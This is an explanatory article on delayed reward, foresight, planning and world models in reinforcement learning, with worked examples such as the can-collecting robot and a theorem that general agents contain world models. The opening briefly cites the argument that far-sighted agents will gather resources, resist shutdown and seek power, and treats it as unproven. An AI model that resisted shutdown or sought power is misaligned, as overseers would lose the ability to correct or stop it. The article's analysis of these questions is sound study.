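# Foresight, planning and instrumental subgoals in reinforcement learning

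## Agents, environments and delayed reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It tries actions, receives rewards that score the results, and shifts towards the behaviour that scores well, without anyone showing it the correct actions. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used the method to train a backgammon program that eventually played better than the best human players, and developers now use it to train language models.

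Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that set reinforcement learning apart. Reward is delayed when an action affects later situations and, through them, all later rewards. The best available action may therefore bring no immediate reward. Sutton and Barto infer that an agent may need foresight. Other writers go further and argue that an agent with foresight will tend to gather resources, resist shutdown and seek power. Both arguments depend on a few definitions.

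### The loop of state, action and reward

The agent chooses actions, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes their interaction in numbered time steps. At step t, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, Sₜ, and chooses an action, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. A run therefore produces the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂ and so on. A step can cover any length of time, so an action might be sending a voltage to a motor or deciding to go to graduate school.

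*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives a numerical example. An agent in state 65 has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15, where it has two possible actions. It takes one of them, receives a reward of −4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives a reward of 5 and moves to state 44, where it has five possible actions. The same action in the same state can have different results because chance plays a part, and the number of actions available to the agent depends on the state its earlier actions led to.

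Sutton and Barto give the example of a battery-powered mobile robot that collects rubbish in an office. It has to decide when to enter another room in search of more rubbish and when to head back to its charger. In the simplest version, the rubbish is empty drink cans and the battery has two levels, high and low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, the robot is stranded until someone rescues it. The whole problem fits in a small table, in which α and β are probabilities that the modeller has to supply.

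| Battery | Action | What happens next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Stays high with probability α, otherwise drops to low | Cans found by searching |
| High | Wait | Stays high | Cans brought by others (fewer) |
| Low | Search | Stays low with probability β | Cans found by searching |
| Low | Search | Runs flat with probability 1 − β; after the rescue the battery is high | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Stays low | Cans brought by others (fewer) |
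| Low | Recharge | Becomes high | 0 |

The last row shows that going home earns no cans. Its only benefit is the state it leaves the robot in.

### Policies, returns and values

A table like this describes a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto write this dependence as p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. They treat it as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If old batteries drained faster than new ones, the robot's state would have to include the battery's age as well as its charge. Often the agent cannot see the full state, and the model is then a *partially observable* MDP. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example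 of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. In a partially observable MDP, an agent does better if it acts on its history of observations rather than on the latest one alone.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a complete policy for the robot.

The reward defines the goal. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the outcome they want and leave the means to the agent. A chess program should get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or for any position before the end, since a program rewarded for taking pieces might take them and lose the game. A designer who follows this advice deliberately delays the reward. The agent makes dozens of moves that earn zero before the game ends, and it has to work out which of them led to the result.

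Because single rewards can mislead in this way, the agent's objective is the expected *return*, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is short-sighted, or myopic. When γ is below 1, an endless series of bounded rewards has a finite discounted total. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps the sum finite.

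Some runs end, as when a game of chess finishes and the next one starts from the opening position. Sutton and Barto represent the end of a run as a *terminal state*, which leads only to itself, with a reward of 0 at every step, so that one formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue. In their robot example, a flat battery is not a terminal state, because the robot is rescued, receives a reward of −3 and goes back to work.

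The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it under a given policy:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. Reward and value can come far apart, and the robot shows how. Sutton and Barto leave its numbers open, so suppose that searching yields 2 cans a step and waiting yields half a can, that α and β are both one half, and that γ is 0.9. The best policy is then to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Each state's value is the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever state follows, which gives two equations:

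v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

The high-battery state has a value of about 13.8, and the low-battery state has a value of about 12.4. A robot with a low battery earns nothing on the step it spends recharging, but its state is worth nearly as much as a full battery because recharging takes only one step. Waiting for cans instead would earn more on the next step, but a policy of waiting forever is worth only 5.

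A state's value can also be lower than its immediate reward. Sutton and Barto analyse a grid of 25 squares on which an agent moves at random, with γ again at 0.9. One square gives a reward of +10 but sends the agent to the edge of the grid, where it is likely to bump into the boundary and receive a reward of −1 each time. The value of that square is 8.8, less than its own reward. Another square gives only +5 but sends the agent to a place where it is less likely to hit the boundary, and its value is 5.3.

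### Supervised learning, bandits and the full problem

Much of machine learning does not involve this difficulty. In supervised learning, a person supplies examples with the right answers, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them, and the system learns to answer correctly for new cases. Its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learner, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, finds out the immediate reward and the next state after it acts, but not which action would have been best in the long run. Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1989), in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, had already observed that tasks with delayed consequences are very common and hard to tackle with supervised methods. To label "recharge" as the right answer for the robot at ten in the morning, for example, a supervisor would need to know how the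 rest of the day was likely to go.

The *bandit* problem lies between supervised learning and the full MDP, and is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The agent has a fixed number of pulls to spread across several machines, each of which pays 1 or 0 with a probability the agent does not know. Its choices earn reward but do not change the machines, so a bandit is an MDP with a single state to which every action returns. In a *contextual* bandit the situation varies, but not in response to the agent's actions. Murphy's examples in *Reinforcement Learning* are a system that picks an advertisement to suit the web page a visitor is reading, and a doctor who picks a treatment for the next patient in a clinical trial.

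A bandit has no delayed consequences for an agent that knows the odds, which can play perfectly by choosing the highest expected immediate reward every time. For an agent that does not know the odds, each pull has a delayed consequence because it also brings information that can improve later choices. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the longer the game will last, the more the agent should explore machines that look inferior. Treating the agent's tally of pulls and payoffs as the state turns the bandit into an MDP in which actions change only what the agent knows.

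In the full reinforcement learning problem, actions also change the state of the environment. Kaelbling and colleagues, in the *Delayed Reward* section of their survey, suggest thinking of such environments as networks of bandit problems. Each action produces an immediate reward and helps determine which bandit problem the agent faces next. An agent that always chose the action with the highest immediate reward might therefore reach a state where no action is rewarded.

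The same contrast appears in the training of language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares training on human preferences with the training of models that use tools. In preference training, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one score, which ends the episode. Zhang and colleagues class this as a degenerate MDP with a single step. It is in effect a contextual bandit, because the response does not affect the next prompt. A model that searches the web or controls a program acts over many steps, sees only part of the state, and can change what it will face next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such systems with the same loop of agent and environment, using the language model as the policy and sometimes as part of the environment. The modeller partly decides how many steps a task has.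 Preference training has one step because Zhang and colleagues count the whole response as one action; if they counted each word as an action, it would have many steps with a reward at the end.

### From delayed consequences to foresight

Sutton and Barto open their textbook with examples: a chess master choosing a move, a controller adjusting an oil refinery, a gazelle calf learning to run, a robot collecting rubbish, and a man called Phil making breakfast. In all of them, the agent's actions affect the future state of the environment, such as the next chess position or the charge in the robot's battery, and so affect the actions and opportunities available to the agent later. Choosing correctly requires accounting for these indirect, delayed consequences, so Sutton and Barto conclude that it "may require foresight or planning".

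The part about correct choice follows from the definitions. Correct choice means the highest expected return, and the return has two components, the next reward and the discounted return from the state that follows:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

An agent that looks only at the reward ignores the second component, which its actions also help determine. Barto, Sutton and Watkins had made the same point in 1989, writing that strategies for such problems must weigh both the short-term and long-term consequences of decisions.

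The step from there to foresight is less certain, as the word "may" indicates. Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that if actions influenced only the immediate reward, a myopic agent could maximise its return by maximising each reward separately. Even when actions do change later states, the action with the highest immediate reward can also be the best one overall. With the numbers used above, a robot with a high battery should search, and searching also brings the most cans right away. The best immediate action differs from the best overall action only when the battery is low, where waiting gives the highest reward on the next step but recharging gives the highest return. Sutton and Barto make a stronger claim about tic-tac-toe against a fallible opponent, where they write that correct behaviour requires planning or foresight.

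"Foresight or planning" also joins two different things. An agent has foresight if its choices respond to later consequences, however it manages this. Planning is narrower. Sutton and Barto define it as deciding on a course of action by considering possible future situations before experiencing them. A robot that works out what will happen if it searches one more room is planning. But a task can require foresight without requiring planning. Another robot may go home on a low battery because it has learned from many past trips that this leads to more reward, or because an engineer wrote the rule in. That robot considers no future situations, yet its behaviour can fit the later consequences just as well. Similarly, Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe learner learns to set traps several moves deep without a model of its opponent or a search through future moves.

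Two questions remain. One is when an agent needs foresight at all, since the action with the best immediate reward is sometimes also the best choice. The other is whether needing foresight leads agents to seek power. The robot recharges so that it can collect cans, but this falls far short of showing that agents with all sorts of goals will gather resources and resist shutdown.

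## When a short-sighted choice goes wrong

The argument for foresight in Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* to their textbook has three premises:

- The agent's actions change the states it will face later.
- Some of those states allow more reward than others.
- The agent's score is the long-run sum of its rewards.

It follows that the action with the best immediate reward, which computer scientists call the *greedy* action, can be wrong.

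The argument needs all three premises. If actions had no effect on later states, the agent would face a bandit problem, where the greedy action is always right once the agent knows the odds. If actions did affect later states but every state offered the same rewards, the agent would lose nothing by ignoring where it ended up, like a cleaning robot in a building where all the rooms are equally dirty.

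Dropping the long-run sum of rewards doesn't prevent the delayed consequences of a choice. If a can-collecting robot with a low battery waits for people to bring it cans, it still misses the cans it could have found after recharging. Those missed cans don't affect its score if only the next reward counts.

Even when all three premises hold, the greedy action is only sometimes wrong. To find out when, the agent has to assign a value to the state each action leads to.

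### The Bellman optimality equation

The *Bellman optimality equation*, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the highest value that any policy can achieve from each state:

v\*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v\*(s′)], summing over all next states s′ and rewards r

On the left, v\*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. On the right, r is the reward on the next step, and γ v\*(s′) is the value of the state that follows, discounted by one step. The agent does not know which reward and state it will get, so the sum weights each possible outcome by its probability, p(s′, r | s, a). The maxₐ operator takes the largest of these sums over all available actions.

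The unknown v\* appears on both sides, so the value of each state depends on the values of others. Each state has one equation, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that together these equations have exactly one solution when the number of states is finite. With the earlier numbers for the can-collecting robot, the solution is about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. The table breaks down the robot's choice when its battery is low.

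| Action | Expected next reward | Discounted value of next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| Recharge | 0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

A short-sighted robot considers only the column of next rewards, so it waits. Waiting once and then recharging would give a return of 11.7, slightly less than the 12.4 from recharging immediately. But the table is the same at the next step, so the robot waits again. It never recharges, and its return is 5.

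Solving the equations directly is rarely practical. The agent would have to know all the probabilities, and the number of states is often enormous. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it this way would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day.

### Take or wait

A simpler example shows exactly where the greedy choice becomes wrong. An agent stands at a fork with two actions. "Take" pays 1 now and nothing ever again. "Wait" pays 0 now and then 1 at every later step. The returns are:

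take: 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1

wait: 0 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

Waiting is better when γ/(1 − γ) > 1, or equivalently when γ > 1/2. At γ = 0.9, waiting returns 9 and taking returns 1, but a short-sighted agent still takes the 1.

Waiting can still be the better choice when the rewards start much later. If the first one arrives k steps after the choice, waiting returns γᵏ/(1 − γ). With γ still at 0.9, that is 1.09 for k = 21 and 0.98 for k = 22, so the agent should wait up to 21 steps for the first reward, but no longer.

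Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, worked out limits on how much short-sightedness can cost an agent that knows its environment perfectly. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of these limits. Let γₑ be the discount factor that determines the agent's score, and let γ be the smaller one that the agent uses to choose. Then:

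loss ≤ d κ (γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γₑ(1 − d))]

d measures how much the choice of action affects the next state. It is 0 when all actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, and 1 when two actions lead to entirely different states. κ is the largest difference in value between any two states, calculated with the agent's own γ. The three factors in the numerator match the three premises of the argument, and if any of them is zero, so is the loss. For a short-sighted agent at the take-or-wait fork, with γₑ = 0.9, both d and κ are 1, so the upper limit on the loss is 9. The actual loss is 8.

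More foresight is not always better than less. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². An agent with γ near 0 goes left. An agent with γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 goes right, because it gives a lot of weight to the 50 and much less to the loss one step later. At γ = 0.9 the right branch is worth only 4.5, and the agent goes left again. If the score is the plain sum of rewards, left totals 10 and right totals 0, so the agent with moderate foresight does worse than the agent with none.

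### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

By the usual rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. This is the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Some planning programs use this figure as their search depth, according to *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015).

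The rule is rough because the weights shrink gradually and never reach zero. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight falls on rewards after the first ten, so the agent at the fork will wait 21 steps for the payments to start, about twice the horizon the rule gives. At γ = 0.99, it would wait 458 steps.

The horizon an agent needs depends on the task. Samiei and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds with horizons from 2 steps upwards. Agents that had to gather 40 scattered items did best with a horizon of 16 steps when the items were closer together and 32 when they were further apart. In another task, with a large prize that vanished after a time limit and small rewards elsewhere, a horizon of 128 steps worked best.

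### Mistakes that last and facts not yet known

Taking the 1 at the take-or-wait fork loses so much reward because the agent can never go back. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* contains an exercise in which the agent returns to the fork after two steps, whichever way it goes. Going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and going right gives 0 and then 2. Right is again the better choice when γ is above 1/2. But at γ = 0.9, one wrong turn loses only 0.8, a tenth of the loss at the take-or-wait fork, because the agent can choose again.

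A proof by Jiang and colleagues contains the general formula for the later reward lost through an irreversible mistake. Suppose two actions lead to different states that the agent can never leave, and one state gives more reward per step than the other. The later rewards then differ by γ/(1 − γ) times the gap per step. This multiplier is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so the agents that discount future rewards least lose most from such a mistake. Irreversible mistakes are especially troublesome for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it can't try again unless someone restarts it. They also give an agent a reason to keep its options open, although the value of doing so depends on its goals.

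When an agent does not know where its actions lead, as with the bandits described earlier, exploring can have a large delayed benefit. Suppose an agent has 100 pulls to divide between two slot machines. The familiar machine pays 1 half the time. The new machine has a 0.4 probability of paying 1 every time, and otherwise never pays. Its expected reward on the next pull is 0.4, against 0.5 for the familiar machine, so a short-sighted agent never tries it and can expect to earn 50. An agent that tries the new machine once, and then stays with whichever machine is better, can expect 69.7. Trying the new machine gives a higher expected total even when only two pulls are left.

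Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They trained agents on records of one machine, which paid half the time, and then gave them 100 pulls to use on that machine or a second one that was not in the records. Agents trained with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always stayed with the familiar machine. Another agent was trained to do well on average across all the odds the second machine might have. It tried that machine briefly before settling on one of the two. It earned slightly less than the penalized agents when the second machine was worse and clearly more when it was better.

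### Rewards that make the greedy choice right

An agent does not need foresight if it faces a bandit problem and knows the odds, or if only its next reward counts. It also does not need foresight if someone changes the rewards so that the greedy action is always the best one overall. Researchers call adding rewards to guide a learner *reward shaping*.

Careless reward shaping changes what the agent should do. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the starting point. Klassen also gives a numerical example in which every move has a reward of −1 and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total. An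 agent that does not discount future rewards can repeat this for ever instead of finishing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards safely. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now gains reward by moving to a state with higher potential, but loses that gain if it returns. Over a whole run, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't change that amount, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

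The designer is free to choose any potential, including the optimal value v\* itself. At the take-or-wait fork with γ = 0.9, v\* is 9 at the fork, 0 after taking and 10 after waiting. The shaped rewards for the first move are then:

take: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −8

wait: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0

A short-sighted agent now waits and behaves exactly like a far-sighted one, but the designer had to solve the problem before writing the rewards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. In either case, someone has given the learner information about the future that it did not work out for itself.

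The potential does not have to be exactly right. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) combines a lower discount factor with a bonus based on a rough estimate of each state's value. In its example, an agent moves along a chain of ten states, and at γ = 0.9 the best policy is always to go right. Halving γ alone produces a short-sighted policy that does not always go right. With γ still halved, adding a bonus based on how well a randomly moving agent does from each state restored the best policy. Moving at random is a poor policy, but its results still showed which end of the chain was better, so the foresight came from experience rather than from a designer who knew the answer.

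### When a longer horizon makes things worse

An agent that plans needs a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. Jiang and colleagues showed that when an agent has to estimate this model from limited data, it can earn more reward by planning with a shorter horizon than the task's.

Their explanation is overfitting, in which a complicated theory fits the noise in a small sample. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only policy that can be optimal is to take the best immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, the predicted transitions matter more, and more policies become candidates. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are optimal for some set of transitions when γ is close enough to 1. A planner with many candidates and little data is likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

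Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss. With n observations of every action in every state, and with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ Rₘₐₓ (γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²] √[log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n]

Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as the planning factor γ rises to γₑ. The second term is the loss from a poor model, which rises with γ and shrinks as n grows. The best γ is therefore usually between 0 and γₑ, and it rises as the data improve.

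Their experiments supported this. They generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, scored the agents at γₑ = 0.99, and gave them between 5 and 50 short runs of data. The best planning factor averaged below 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. The same pattern appeared in a planner that had a perfect model but could sample only a limited number of possible futures.

The argument for foresight still holds, because the score still depends on distant rewards and the shorter horizon is only a way to score better with a bad model. The effects of a poor choice also faded quickly in the random environments, because each action led to one of five states by chance. At the take-or-wait fork, by contrast, an agent that plans with γ below 1/2 loses 8 out of 9 however little data it has. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*,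 likewise found that the benefit of a lower discount factor depends heavily on the data, including how much there is and how quickly the environment mixes. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) rules the method out for long tasks with sparse rewards, such as reaching a distant goal.

Long horizons also cause trouble because errors build up. An agent that plans many steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that a small error per step can produce an error in the predicted return that grows with the square of the horizon. One-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work for long-range planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a single task. At the longer of two horizons, agents planning with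 the two most accurate versions did worse than an agent acting at random.

Learned estimates of value have a similar weakness. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest task. They attribute much of the problem to updating each estimate from the estimate one step later, which passes errors back along the whole chain. Updating from the estimate 64 steps later held up better as a test task grew longer. This shortens the chain of estimates without making the agent short-sighted, because γ was 1 in that test and distant rewards counted in full.

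Ni and colleagues made long planning work with learned models. They trained a set of models on the same data and stopped each imagined run when the models disagreed too much. Their agents routinely planned 64 to 512 steps ahead and matched the leading cautious methods across 33 datasets. Versions with short horizons failed because an imagined run has to end with a guess at the value of everything afterwards, and those guesses tended to be too high. At γ = 0.99, the weight of the guess falls from 99% after one step to 53% after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512.

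## Learned values, planning and models of the environment

A task that needs foresight does not always need planning, as Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe learner shows. An agent can learn about later consequences by storing values learned through trial and error, practising on imagined experience, or searching through possible futures at the moment of choice. In a familiar task, all three can lead to the same behaviour. They differ in how much real experience the agent needs and how fast it adapts when something changes.

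### Values learned by trial and error

Suppose a corridor has four squares, A, B, C and D. Stepping out of D earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step along the corridor earns 0. At A, the agent can also leave at once for a reward of 0.5. With γ at 0.9, walking the corridor has a value of 0.9³, or 0.729, so the agent should walk.

A standard method called Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The number estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After every step, the agent adjusts it:

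Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The update applies the Bellman optimality equation to one observed step at a time, so the agent does not need to know any probabilities.

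With α at 1 and all numbers starting at 0, the stored values for walking change as follows:

| After walk | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first walk, the agent updates the values of A, B and C before it receives any reward, so only D's value changes. On the second walk, it steps from C to D, where the stored value is 1, and raises C's value to 0.9. The value spreads back one square per walk and reaches A on the fourth.

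A purely greedy agent would never get that far, because once it had tried leaving, it would compare 0.5 with 0 at A and leave every time. Q-learners therefore take some actions at random. They can also update from an estimate several steps ahead, which passes the reward back to earlier states faster.

After the fourth walk, the agent compares two stored numbers, 0.729 and 0.5, and walks because the first is larger. It has the foresight to pass up an immediate reward for a larger one that arrives on its fourth step, but it doesn't predict any future states. Researchers call an agent *model-free* if it has no explicit world model and *model-based* if it has one.

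### Imagined practice and search

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from the early 1990s, keeps the stored values and adds a world model. After each real step, the agent updates its values as before and records where the action led. It then picks recorded actions at random and updates its values from each one, as if it had just taken that action again.

In the corridor, Dyna needs only one real walk. The record then contains four moves, and the agent has to draw the moves from C, B and A in that order, which takes 12 imagined moves on average. Dyna does this planning between real moves, and when it has to act, it looks up a value as a Q-learner does.

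MuZero, a program that DeepMind researchers described in 2020, chooses actions by applying Monte Carlo tree search to a learned model of its environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its example of an agent that plans with an explicit model. Starting from the current state, MuZero simulates a move and its result, then further moves, and mostly explores the sequences that look best so far. It cannot follow every sequence to the end, so it uses a learned value to score the states where it stops.

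Mixtures like this are common. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats search at the time of acting, simulated practice and direct action from a learned policy as complementary ways to use knowledge of the world.

### When the goal or the environment changes

The methods respond differently when the corridor changes. In each case, the agent has learned to walk the corridor and has also tried leaving, and then meets one of three changes. The table shows how many times it walks without reward before it switches to leaving, or whether it finds a new opportunity.

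| Change | Stored values only | Dyna | Search four moves deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator announces that the reward after D is now 0 | 4 wasted walks | None, after about 20 imagined moves | None |
| Without warning, stepping out of B ends the run with nothing | 2 wasted walks | 1 | 1 |
| Without warning, a shortcut opens from A to D | Misses it unless a random action finds it | Same | Same |

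The agent that has only stored values cannot use the announcement, because it keeps no separate record of rewards. It has to walk to the end and find nothing there, and the drop in value then spreads back one square per walk, as the earlier rise did. Dyna can correct the reward in its model and practise until its values are right. The searching agent can use the new reward in its next choice if its search reaches the end of the corridor. A search only two moves deep would stop at C and rely on the outdated stored value of 0.9.

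All three agents go wrong once after the second change, because the models were wrong too. After that, an agent with a model does not have to relearn the value of every earlier square by experience. It still has to explore, though, because it cannot plan to use a passage that is missing from its model, such as the shortcut.

The result in the first row also depends on a model that keeps rewards separate from everything else. MuZero's learned model predicts rewards, values and good moves for the game it is playing, but does not have to reproduce the full next position, so it may lack details that would matter for a different goal.

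### Models hidden in stored values

A model-free agent has no explicit world model, and if it has only one goal, its values often lack the information that a model would contain. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single rewarded square. The best achievable value of any other square is γᵈ, where d is its distance from the reward. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the values show whether an action brings the agent closer to the reward but not which square it leads to.

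Inferring an action's effects from its value is harder when those effects are random. Suppose an action can lead to three states with values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and its expected value, ignoring discounting, is 0.5. The action might always lead to the middle state, or it might lead to each of the other two half the time. Values for a second goal can distinguish these cases. If the middle state has a value of 1 for that goal and the other two have a value of 0, the action is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

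Letcher and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. For a given action in a given state, each goal g supplies one equation:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)] = Q_g(s, a), summing over all next states s′

In these equations, the values and rewards are known and the probabilities are unknown. In a finite environment where actions can have random results, the agent generally needs at least as many goals as there are states for the equations to have a single solution. If each action has only one possible result, one goal is enough, provided that no two states have the same value, unlike the equidistant squares of the maze.

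P-learning adjusts a candidate model of the environment until it agrees with the agent's values. In three versions of a small world of four connected rooms, it recovered the environment almost perfectly from 1 goal when moves were certain, 4 when wind disturbed them and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, 4 goals gave an accurate model even though the theory for continuous environments did not guarantee it.

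The Reacher agent had trained only to reach positions. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the model they had extracted from it, and these policies were close to optimal at reaching set rotation speeds. The original agent's values contained enough information for the new task, but the researchers had to extract it and train on it, so having the information needed for planning is not the same as planning.

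### Models hidden in choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that uses only the agent's choices. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state, and every state can be reached from every other. Instead of rewards, the agent receives goals, each a sequence of subgoals such as "reach this state next" or "reach that state eventually".

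A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

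Theorem 1 states that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound at goal depth 11 is √[0.5 / (10 × 0.9)], or about 0.24. The estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, which is too imprecise to be much use as a model. At depth 101, the bound falls to about 0.07. Getting it down to 0.01 takes a depth of more than 5,500.

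Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 101 its choices still determine the same probability to within 0.22. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, it is about 0.015 at depth 101 and δ = 0.1, so the agent's choices need not distinguish the transition from one that never happens.

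In the proof, to find the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the questioner gives the agent a series of goals, each with two alternatives. Both alternatives require the agent to take action a from state s a fixed number of times, returning to s each time. The agent achieves the first if the result is s′ at most k times, and the second if the result is s′ more than k times. Its first action commits it to one alternative and reveals which one it is pursuing.

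The questioner then raises k step by step. With 50 tries and a true probability of 0.3, an optimal agent bets on "more than k" until k reaches 15, then switches, and dividing 15 by 50 recovers the probability of 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. Each try uses two subgoals and the opening action uses one, so 50 tries make a goal of depth 101.

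Theorem 2 covers short-sighted agents, whose goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Suppose one action produces the desired state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The agent picks the first, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, because it only needs to rank its actions. In the long bets, by contrast, the agent has to choose as if it knew roughly how often something happens.

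Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, since any agent that can handle enough long goals must have learned a world model. They add that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as an agent that searches. The theorem does not apply to the corridor walker, which has only one goal.

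### How far the theorem reaches

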